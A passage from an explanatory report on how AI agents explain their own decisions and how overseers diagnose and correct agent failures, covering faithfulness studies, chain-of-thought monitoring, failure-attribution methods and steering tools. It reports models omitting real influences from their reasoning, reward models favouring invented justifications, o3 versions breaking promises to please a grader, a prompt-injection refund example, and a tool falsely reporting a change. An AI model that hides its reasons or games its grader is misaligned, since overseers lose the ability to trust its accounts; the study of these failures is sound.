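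Without further instructions, the models mostly proposed valid changes that were much too large. The changes proposed by OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but on house prices they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42 per cent of the full range of the data. When asked to make a house expensive, o3 often proposed the largest possible house, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is true but unhelpful, like telling the loan applicant to close every card and repay every debt when $1,750 would do.

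When asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite mistake and changed too little. On the income data, the share of valid changes fell from 97 per cent to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 15 per cent of cases, up from 3 per cent. Random variation in the models' predictions doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91 per cent of its invalid changes stayed invalid under every wording.

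An applicant who followed such advice would repay $1,000, reapply and be refused again. The lender would do better to compute a flipset, or at least to run its model on the suggested change before passing it on. The manager wants to change the agent's instructions rather than the customer's complaint, but she can test the agent's suggestions in the same way. If it proposes a rule that would have stopped the refund, she can add the rule and rerun old complaints before relying on it.

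### Why a model gives the wrong reason

A wrong account can have at least three causes, and a different response suits each of them.

A model may have no access to the real cause of its action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites an argument that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without any extra information about that process. An agent asked to explain a refund it issued yesterday may have only the trace to work from, so it gives a likely reason, much as an outsider would. Asking it for a better explanation would then only produce another plausible one.

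Models do have some of this access, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanation was the better guide to its later behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models can report something about themselves that an outsider would miss.

A second cause is omission. The influence appears in the reasoning or can be detected inside the model, but is missing from the account people read. In a keyword search, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found hints acknowledged in 87.5 per cent of models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers. A keyword can appear in reasoning it didn't influence, so the first figure may be too high, but the gap is large. The support worker who sees only the agent's replies would miss a lot that the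 manager could find in the trace.

The reasoning trace can also have gaps. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for factors that change a model's decisions but that its reasoning doesn't cite as grounds. In hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, the search found effects of gender and race, as well as effects nobody had been looking for, such as those of fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. The results don't show whether the models lacked access to these influences or had access and didn't mention them. Either way, the overseer has to look at the pattern of decisions to find them.

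### Training that rewards accounts people like

The remaining cause is training, which often uses a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. It can give a convincing reason a higher score than a true one. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the reward model to score pairs of responses in which a cue had changed the answer. In one pair about the temple mounds, the response that openly deferred to the professor scored 0, and the response that made up archaeological support for the wrong answer scored 9. GPT-4o scored the misleading responses higher for every model and cue they tested.

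This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that companies use, but the mechanism is plausible. Whoever scores a response usually doesn't know that the model would have answered differently without the cue, so they take a remark about deferring to a professor for confusion and the invented archaeology for competence. Chua and Evans also cite earlier work on human feedback, in which the reward model for Claude 2 scored answers that supported the user's opinion higher than correct ones.

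Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how training can teach a model to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that does what its developer wants. The researchers therefore made the grader and the developer disagree. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

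The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader's preference far more closely, whatever that preference was. This version wasn't the o3 that OpenAI released, and the test measured whether the model kept a promise, not whether it explained itself truthfully. But explanations can be scored too. Suppose the kitchen-goods shop rated its agent's explanations by how satisfied the manager was with them. "I misread the date" would probably score well because it is short, apologetic and easy to act on. An agent trained on those ratings could learn to give that reply whatever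 caused the error.

This is a reason for developers not to score a model's written reasoning. OpenAI accidentally did so while training some models, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 per cent of the added concern about deploying those models. But leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee openness. Young reports that when the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

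### When a model can't do the task without writing

Some researchers reply that most of these failures come from tasks that are too easy. A model can answer a simple multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, so the text may only justify an answer it has already reached. If it has to work the problem out in writing, the text should be more informative. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report that monitoring worked almost perfectly in Emmons and colleagues' experiments on tasks that required written reasoning.

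Duzan and Stickland found that a model's written reasoning reveals an influence more often when the model has to work through several facts to be influenced. They replaced a plain remark about an airline with a chain of facts: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and that second company was fined for withholding overtime. A model had to trace the chain before the fine could affect its choice. For remarks that could be converted this way, the reasoning showed the influence in 51 per cent of influenced choices, up from 12 per cent. It still omitted the influence in about half of them. Most models needed to write out their reasoning once a chain had six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed to only at 15. Stronger models may therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

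Bürger and colleagues tested the argument more strictly. Their method compares how often a model gives an answer when a fact is present, $p_1$, with how often it gives the same answer when the fact is missing, $p_0$. At least this share of the answers given with the fact present must owe something to it:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the shop's agent grants 80 per cent of late refund requests from angry customers, but only 60 per cent when someone rewrites the same requests calmly. Then $R$ is 0.25, so anger influenced at least a quarter of the refunds to angry customers. If the agent's reasoning mentions anger as a factor in only 5 per cent of the refunds to angry customers, it leaves anger out of at least four-fifths of the refunds that anger influenced. The formula can't show which refunds those were.

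In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. Bürger and colleagues kept only the cases in which it had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. Where the patient's sex had a noticeable effect, it influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses on average, yet the written reasoning almost never gave it as a factor. The patient's sex must have worked mostly by changing the reasoning along the way, because it had about 7 per cent of its usual effect when the researchers supplied it only after the reasoning had reached an answer.

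A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem but not need to mention everything that influences it. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal an influence reliably when handling the influence itself takes many consecutive steps. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on harmless tasks.

If they are right, the two refund agents differ in how much their reasoning will reveal. An agent that counts the days since a purchase may well write out the calculation, so the manager can see that it started from the wrong date. A preference for closing complaints quickly requires no calculation, so it can influence every decision without being written down. Written reasoning would therefore be better at exposing errors than at exposing wrong goals, although no study here has tested that comparison directly.

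Written reasoning can still help an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can provide useful evidence even when it doesn't faithfully explain an answer. For instance, a trace that mentions fast closure gives the manager something to investigate, even if she can't tell how much it mattered. She can take little reassurance, though, from a trace that doesn't mention it. *Monitoring Monitorability* also lists reasons to expect written reasoning to become less informative over time, including training that rewards shorter reasoning and larger models that depend on it less.

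### Testing a stated reason

The manager should treat what her agent says about itself as a hypothesis and test it by changing something. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. In his example, a doctor learns that a system linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at the patient's age, but the doctor knows that this patient is an exception. The doctor can spot the error because the explanation is specific. "I misread the date" is also specific enough to test, but "I wanted to help the customer" is hard to test because it predicts almost nothing about what the agent will do.

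Before hiring a programmer, the manager could take 100 late complaints that the agent had paid, spell out the dates by hand and run them again. Suppose the agent still pays 97 of them. She asks for another reason, and it replies that the customers were upset. She rewrites the complaints in a calm tone, and it still pays 95. In two afternoons, she has ruled out both explanations as the main cause without paying for a useless repair.

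She can also test a reason that the agent never gave. She suspects that it does whatever closes a complaint soonest, so she adds a sentence to each complaint saying that the customer will accept a refusal without arguing. Now it pays only 20. That fits her suspicion, but the agent might also have taken the sentence to mean that the customer didn't really want the money. She then adds the sentence to some valid requests, made ten days after purchase, along with a clear statement that the customer does want a refund. The agent refuses most of those too, which neither a misread date nor sympathy for upset customers would explain. She now has good grounds for changing the score.

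## Finding the step that made an agent's run fail

The second shop's agent, which misreads dates, went through five steps when it refunded the kettle:

1. It opened the refund policy and found the 30-day limit.
2. It looked up the order, which gave the purchase date as 04/03.
3. It concluded that the purchase was 17 days old.
4. It paid the refund.
5. It wrote to the customer.

The shop's manager wants to know which step to fix. One can treat this as a recourse problem, with the trace in place of the loan applicant's features, and look for the smallest change to one step that would have turned the failure into a success:

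$$\min_{i,\,r} \; d(\tau_i, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\tau[i \leftarrow r]) = 1$$

Here $\tau$ is the trace, $\tau_i$ is step $i$, and $r$ is a replacement for that step. $\tau[i \leftarrow r]$ is the run that results if $r$ replaces step $i$ and the agent continues from there. The check $V$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $d$ measures the size of the edit. Changing "17" to "47" in step 3 is a solution, because this agent follows the policy once it has the right date.

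Unlike the lender's model, an agent may do something different each time it continues from step 3, which makes it much harder to tell whether an edit has worked.

### Why reading the log is not enough

Step 4 only carries out what the agent decided at step 3, though a quick reader might blame step 4 because that is when the money leaves. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example. A customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, pays, and sends a confirmation. Someone who blamed the payment step might restrict payments and never notice that customers can give the agent orders.

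Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the responsible step by reading the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and they treat the earliest decisive error as the responsible step. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

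The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best method for naming the step that caused the failure was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, with around 100 steps, the models almost never found the right step.

In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the best accuracy so far on the whole benchmark, 52.7 per cent. Their method, DeFA, uses a language model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones. The model then marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task and traces where each error came from and what it affected. Finally, it judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA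 correctly identified step 16. When the researchers removed the links between errors and their effects from the final judgement, accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent, even though the model could still choose from the same steps. On long logs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA was right only 17.2 per cent of the time.

Part of the progress comes from better models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted recent models to find the step that made the run fail. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on Who&When's shorter logs, finding the step in 52.4 per cent of them, and Opus 4.8 did best on the longer ones, with 39.3 per cent. The study also found that small models may contain information about the right step that their answers leave out. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations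 found the step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In several of these, the agents had made more than one attempt at the task, each with its own mistake. In one attempt, a coordinating agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

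A high score can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by airline and retail support agents. Only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, and the point where it stopped was by convention labelled as the failing step. On several sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time without using the content of the run. For these failures, knowing which step was missing would be more useful.

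An overseer who will check the trace anyway may need only a short list of suspect steps. In one test, the three steps that *RecordRoute* (2026) ranked highest included the one labelled as causing the failure in more than three-quarters of cases, compared with about half for a rule that favoured the earliest steps.

### Replacing a step and rerunning the rest

A reader of the log can only guess that changing a step would have helped. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, describe a way to test such guesses, which they released in May:

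1. For each step except the last, a language model proposes three small corrections.
2. The system puts each correction in place, keeps everything before it, and reruns everything after it.
3. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of the three reruns succeeds, and 0 otherwise.
4. For each step that scores 1, the system keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

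With $K = 3$ corrections $r_1, r_2, r_3$ for step $i$, the score is

$$R_i = \max_{k \le K} V(\tau[i \leftarrow r_k])$$

In the kettle case, step 3 should score 1, because changing "17" to "47" leads to a refusal. This edit changes only one of the six words in "The purchase is 17 days old". But step 4 would also score 1, since replacing "pay" with "refuse" prevents the payment too. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the step where the agent made the decision from the step where it carried it out.

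Bonagiri and colleagues tried CausalFlow on four kinds of task and compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

| Task | CausalFlow's repairs | Self-Refine's repairs | Evidence that a CausalFlow repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 173 of 330 failures (52.4%) | 2.9% | A model's judgement |
| Short Python programs | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | Tests run on the code |
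| Hard questions that need web searches | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | A model's judgement |
| Medical questions that need web searches | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | A model's judgement |

In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. Self-Refine repaired almost twice the share of failed programs that CausalFlow did, but Bonagiri and colleagues point out that it rewrote more of the code to do so. That matters little to someone who only wants a working program, but a small edit is more useful to someone trying to learn what went wrong.

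The system reran the work only for the programs. For the other 354 repairs, nearly two-thirds of the total, a model predicted or graded the outcome. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand for each kind of web question. Excluding unclear cases, they agreed with the model on 90.9 per cent of the hard questions and 86.2 per cent of the medical ones. These results are fairly reassuring about the grading, but the samples are small.

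CausalFlow also showed the right answer to the model that proposed corrections, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell from 62.6 to 41.4 per cent on the hard web questions, though it rose slightly on the programs. An overseer investigating a new failure may not know the right answer.

Recording each step in the form CausalFlow requires can make an agent less accurate. On the maths problems, an ordinary agent solved 88.1 per cent and the recorded agent solved 75 per cent. Repairs brought the recorded agent back to 88.1 per cent, which only made up for the accuracy lost through recording.

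### When luck looks like a repair

Suppose an agent has failed, but would succeed 20 per cent of the time if someone simply reran it from the same point. If someone tests three useless corrections to a step, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 1 - 0.512 = 0.488$$

The step would therefore have a 49 per cent chance of scoring 1 even though none of the corrections had any effect. If the trace has ten such steps and the reruns are independent, at least one will almost certainly be wrongly identified as the cause of the failure. Trying ten corrections per step raises the chance of a false alarm at each step to 89 per cent.

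Luck can affect the programs too. Code that passes its tests once will normally pass them again, but each correction is a new attempt at writing the code, and a new attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the supposed error. The comparison in *CausalFlow* doesn't show how often this happened, because it defines the repair rate of an agent without a repair method as zero. Giving that agent a second try would have been a better baseline.

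The manager can avoid the problem by rerunning the complaint from step 3 many times both with and without the correction. If the agent refuses the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the correct date and in 4 of 20 without it, the correction clearly makes a difference. If it refuses in 5 runs with the correct date and 4 without it, she has learned only that the agent's decision varies from run to run.

### Comparing the outcomes of many reruns

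Shah's Causal Agent Replay, from June 2026, keeps everything before a given step, lets the agent make that decision again without any edit, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times for each step and records how often the run ends badly.

Suppose the second shop's agent misreads an ambiguous date half the time, and otherwise follows the policy. The reruns would look like this:

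| The agent decides again from | Reruns that pay the late refund |
|---|---|
| Step 1, opening the policy | 50% |
| Step 2, looking up the order | 50% |
| Step 3, working out the age of the purchase | 50% |
| Step 4, paying the refund | 100% |
| Step 5, writing to the customer | 100% |

Steps 1 and 2 appear to matter as much as step 3 only because a rerun from either one gives the agent another chance to read the date correctly. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. Here that is step 3, because after it the agent is committed to paying.

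Each percentage has a margin of error. If the agent pays in 10 of 20 reruns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the rate for step 3 from 100 per cent, but detecting smaller effects would require more reruns.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the shop adds a second check of the date. The agent misreads the date in 30 per cent of runs, the check fails independently in 30 per cent, and a late refund goes out only if both happen. After a run with both errors, Causal Agent Replay can keep one error, both or neither, and let the agent decide the other steps again.

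| Errors kept from the failed run | Chance of a late refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Only the misread date | 30% |
| Only the failed check | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping the misread date raises the chance by 21 percentage points if the check is free to work, and by 70 points if the check has failed. The average of the two is the misreading's share of the responsibility:

$$\varphi_{\text{date}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

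The check gets the same share, so together they account for 91 points, exactly the difference between 9 and 100 per cent. This way of dividing credit is called the Shapley value, and SHAP is also based on it. Measuring each step's effect with the other error left in place would instead give each step 70 points, and the total of 140 would be far too high.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process with this structure. The two steps that mattered got 0.44 and 0.45, the third got about zero, and the total was 0.909 instead of the exact 0.91. The test is useful because the right answer is known in advance, which is rarely true of a real trace. But a three-step process is much simpler than a real agent. The number of combinations doubles with every step and passes a million at 20 steps, so on longer traces the method has to estimate the shares from a random sample of combinations.

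### Forming a guess first and then testing it

Testing every step is wasteful if the log already contains clues to where the problem is. Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, first has a model read the log and propose what went wrong in each attempt at the task. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and reruns the system three times. It counts a guess as validated only if at least two reruns succeed. If reruns succeed 20 per cent of the time anyway, a useless edit would pass this test about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent under CausalFlow's rule.

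DoVer also checks whether the agents carried out the edit. In one case, its hypothesis was that an agent had failed to find a file, so its edit instructed the agent to open it. The agent did so, but the run still failed, because the agent had already opened that file the first time, and this refuted the hypothesis. In another case, the edit instructed an agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time, so that rerun's failure didn't show whether the hypothesis was wrong.

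Reruns succeeded 18 to 28 per cent of the time on general research tasks and 49 per cent of the time on maths problems. On the two harder sets of research tasks, 58 and 67 per cent of the tests were inconclusive. These cases could still be informative, and DoVer solved three previously inconclusive tasks after the researchers gave the browsing agent a way to scroll to the bottom of a page and improved how it read PDFs.

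DeFA asks a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the agent. This takes about nine model calls per log and can't cause a second unwanted payment, but the result remains a hypothesis. A manager could use DeFA to choose a few steps that likely caused the failure, then use reruns to test only those.

### From the faulty step to a lasting correction

After finding step 3, the manager still doesn't know what to change. She could spell out the dates in the shop's records, add an instruction about date formats, or switch to a model that reads them more reliably. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends repeating the failed run while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the cause is still unclear, the failure stays labeled "unknown". This matters because a company that always blames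 the model may train it to work around a broken tool.

There is some evidence that diagnosing one run can help with later ones. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written guidance that agents followed for spreadsheet tasks. On 100 new tasks, agents with this guidance scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents whose guidance came from the original method of analysing failures. A program made the revisions, so the result doesn't show how well people would use the diagnoses.

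### What reruns require

The manager can't test a correction unless she can tell whether a run succeeded. She can check refunds against the written policy, but it would be harder to check whether the agent had handled an upset customer well. If a model graded that, its mistakes would affect every comparison.

She also has to restore everything to its state before the step, including the order, the agent's memory and the payment system. Ordinary logs often don't contain enough information for this. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for their tests because the published logs recorded only the agents' messages. Reruns must also use a copy of the payment system, or each one will send real money. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason.

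The customer is harder to copy. If the agent refuses the refund, the customer's next message will differ from the one in the log, so someone or something has to write a new one. A model can play the customer, but the results may depend on which model it is. Naagarajan and Streif found that a method for detecting failures from the text of a conversation worked well when GPT-4o played the customer, but was hardly better than chance when another model did.

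The number of reruns also grows with the length of the trace. Rerunning the agent 20 times from each of five steps takes 100 reruns in the kettle case, and a trace with 100 steps would need 2,000. That many reruns could be worthwhile for a fault that affects hundreds of refunds, but not for a single mistake that the support worker can reverse.

### Runs that succeed at the wrong goal

All of these methods start from a run that someone has labeled a failure. At the first shop, the agent's score counts the quick refund as a success, so if the manager judged runs by that score, nobody would look for a faulty step.

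She could instead judge the run by the refund policy, which would make it a failure. But CausalFlow would give the payment step a score of 1, because replacing "pay" with "refuse" would make this run follow the policy. That repair would correct only this kettle refund, and the agent would still pay the next late request.

Rerunning the agent repeatedly would give her a better clue. If it pays the refund in nearly every rerun, whichever step it starts from, no single decision explains the refund. The cause is more likely something that affects the whole run, such as the agent's instructions or training. But a clock that runs three weeks behind would produce the same pattern, so she should check the clock before she pays for retraining.

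## Pausing, editing and undoing an agent's work

The agent keeps answering complaints while the manager tests it. Someone has to decide whether to let it continue, often knowing far less than the manager will after a week of reruns. People can intervene before, during and after a run, and some controls require much more understanding than others.

| Control | When a person uses it | What the person needs to know |
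|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | Before any run | What each permission lets the agent do, and the worst that could follow |
| Approve a plan | Before the agent acts | What the agent intends to do, and which steps nobody can reverse |
| Approve an action | Just before that action | What exactly it will change |
| Pause or stop | During a run | That something may be wrong |
| Edit a message | During a pause | Which message led the agent astray, and what to put in its place |
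| Return to a checkpoint | After an error | The last point at which the run was still sound |
| Undo | After the agent has acted | What the agent changed, and how to reverse each change |

Pausing requires the least. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is about to do harm, $H$ is the cost of that harm and $C$ is the cost of waiting, a pause is worthwhile when

$$pH > C$$

Suppose the support worker sees that the agent is about to refund a $40 kettle without opening the policy. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the refund is wrong, and checking would take $3 worth of her time. The expected loss from letting the refund through is 0.25 × $40, or $10, which is more than $3, so she should pause the agent even if she has no idea why it skipped the policy.

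To edit the run, she needs to know where it went wrong and what to write instead. If she finds the right message half the time, and half of her corrections to it work, a quarter of her edits will succeed. An automated search can suggest where the fault is and how to correct it, but she still has to test its suggestions. This agent closes a complaint in under a minute, so she can edit the run only if she has already paused it. A warning therefore has to reach her before the payment, though the full diagnosis can come later.

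### Going back to an earlier point

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that work by sending one another messages. The researchers first interviewed five developers of such teams. Agents would often carry out the first few steps of a sensible plan and then get stuck, and the developers had to restart the whole task to test any change. AGDebugger lets them return to the point where things were still going well:

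1. Before an agent processes a message, the tool saves a checkpoint, which is a record of every agent's state at that moment.
2. The user chooses an earlier message and either edits it or leaves it alone.
3. The tool restores the checkpoint from just before that message and starts a new branch of the conversation, called a fork. It keeps the old branch for comparison.
4. The agents process the message again and continue from there.

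Forks let a person test a counterfactual by hand, by comparing runs with and without an edit.

The developer of each agent has to decide what a checkpoint contains. An agent that only runs code may need almost nothing. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position. It doesn't save the state of programs running inside the page or anything on the website's servers, which would probably be impossible to restore. Epperson and colleagues settle for a "good enough" checkpoint that puts the agent close to where it was, and they rely on the agent to look at its surroundings again before it continues.

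Returning an agent to a checkpoint can go badly wrong when the agent has already acted on the world. Suppose the support worker returns the refund agent to the checkpoint just before it refunded the kettle. The agent's memory no longer contains the refund, but the customer still has the money. If the agent issues the refund again, the shop pays it twice. Before letting the agent continue, the support worker has to reverse the first refund or tell the agent about it. A tool that offers checkpoints should therefore list, for each checkpoint, everything the agent has changed outside itself since then.

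### How well people steer agents

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on runs in which a team of five agents had failed to answer a question. In one run, the agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. They exchanged 71 messages, totaling more than 6,000 words, and gave the wrong answer.

In the first part of the study, six people with computing backgrounds had 15 minutes per run to find the errors. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 minutes on average before they edited anything. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger to a reduced version without resets, but they described the errors equally well with both.

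In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. The eight people made 24 edits in total. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

These people already had a list of errors, so their main difficulty was working out how to fix them. Some wrote reasonable instructions that the agent could not carry out. The browsing agent could do only one thing per instruction, so it failed when someone told it to visit three websites. Nobody changed an agent's settings, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something. An explanation meant to help people edit a run should describe what kinds of instruction the agent can follow, much as a loan applicant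 needs to know which changes are possible.

People also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents might behave differently by chance, or an edit might have no visible effect until several messages later. After several attempts, one participant used capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise the whole page. The two people who succeeded had both edited messages near the start of the conversation. Early edits may work better because there are fewer existing messages to outweigh them, but two successes are too few to establish a rule.

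Two successes among eight people also give only a very rough estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. Nobody attempted the steering task without AGDebugger, so the result doesn't show how much the tool helped.

### Stepping through a run

Programmers have long used breakpoints, places where a program halts so that they can inspect it. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) applies this idea to agents that write software. It can halt an agent before and after each call to its language model or to a tool. The developer can then change the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its result. AgentStepper also records every change the agent makes to the code.

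Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in their study. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read ordinary logs. The first of three tasks was to answer 14 questions about what an agent had done, and the other two were each to find a bug in an agent's program. Hutter and Pradel left one AgentStepper user out of the bug-finding results because they already knew the two agents.

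| Result | Ordinary logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score for understanding the run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

People's general understanding barely improved with AgentStepper, but they found many more bugs, perhaps because it showed them whether the code had changed. In one bug, a tool reported that it had changed a file when it had not. The log contained only the false report, while AgentStepper also showed that the code was the same as before. The manager of the shop could similarly compare her agent's messages with the shop's bank records.

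Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference in bugs found for both tasks, but a simple calculation gives weaker evidence. In each task, one of the six people with logs found the bug, compared with three of the five with AgentStepper. Suppose the same four people would have found the bug with either method. Dividing the eleven people at random would still put at least three of those four in the AgentStepper group about 20 per cent of the time. Combining the two tasks lowers this to about 5 per cent, but only if each person's two attempts are treated as unrelated. The participants also worked with recordings of finished runs, so the study tested AgentStepper's display but not its controls for pausing and editing.

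*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen for watching several long runs at once and interrupting an agent with a new instruction. Using it, eight people answered questions about recorded runs in an average of 90 seconds, compared with 145 seconds on an existing screen. Their accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the existing screen, but part of this difference came from one person who scored only 50 per cent on the existing screen. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people could steer a running agent.

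They did test a language model in that role. It compared each agent's files with the task and told the agent what was missing. For one small model, this raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent. But the task was to produce 15 files, and a missing file is much easier to notice than a wrong goal.

Studies with eight or twelve people can uncover obstacles, because one person who can't tell whether an edit worked is enough to show that the problem exists. They can also detect very large differences between tools, but they can't show whether a three-point gain in understanding is real, or how much a tool would help people correct agents in their ordinary work.

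### What developers do in practice

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight:

- Before assigning a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
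- They drew up a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces.
- They watched the agent work.
- They reviewed the finished code.

Most of the developers never chose to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and some relied on crude signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had found that giving an agent the right information midway didn't get it back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting avoids the need to find the faulty step. It wastes the work already done, but these developers lost little because they gave their agents small tasks. A checkpoint would be much more useful for an agent that has worked for hours.

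The developers discussed review more than any other kind of oversight, and they had found ways to shorten it. They treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done, skimmed its output for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know themselves. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is risky if the agent writes the tests too. Suppose the second shop's agent, which reads 04/03 as 3 April, writes a program to calculate the age of a purchase. If it also writes a test and works out the expected answer from the same wrong date, the program will pass despite the error. Several developers recognised that passing tests are only reliable evidence if the tests are good, and one argued that people should take full responsibility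 for the tests.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This is partly right, because reading every line would use up much of the time an agent saves. Developers also feel they have to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent has changed something else. But the interviews don't show how many errors developers miss by taking these shortcuts, and the people interviewed were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies. A support worker with no training in programming would probably find it harder to notice what an agent had done wrong.

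### Approvals that people stop reading

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. People who have to approve one routine action after another stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue, and people who leave the work to an agent lose the skill needed to judge it. The argument extends what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

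Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If companies train agents on those approvals, the agents will produce more such summaries, and overseers will read even less carefully. This is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The argument also isn't independent of the interviews with developers, since Passi worked on both papers and the later one cites the earlier.

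There is stronger evidence for approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the actions are probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command.

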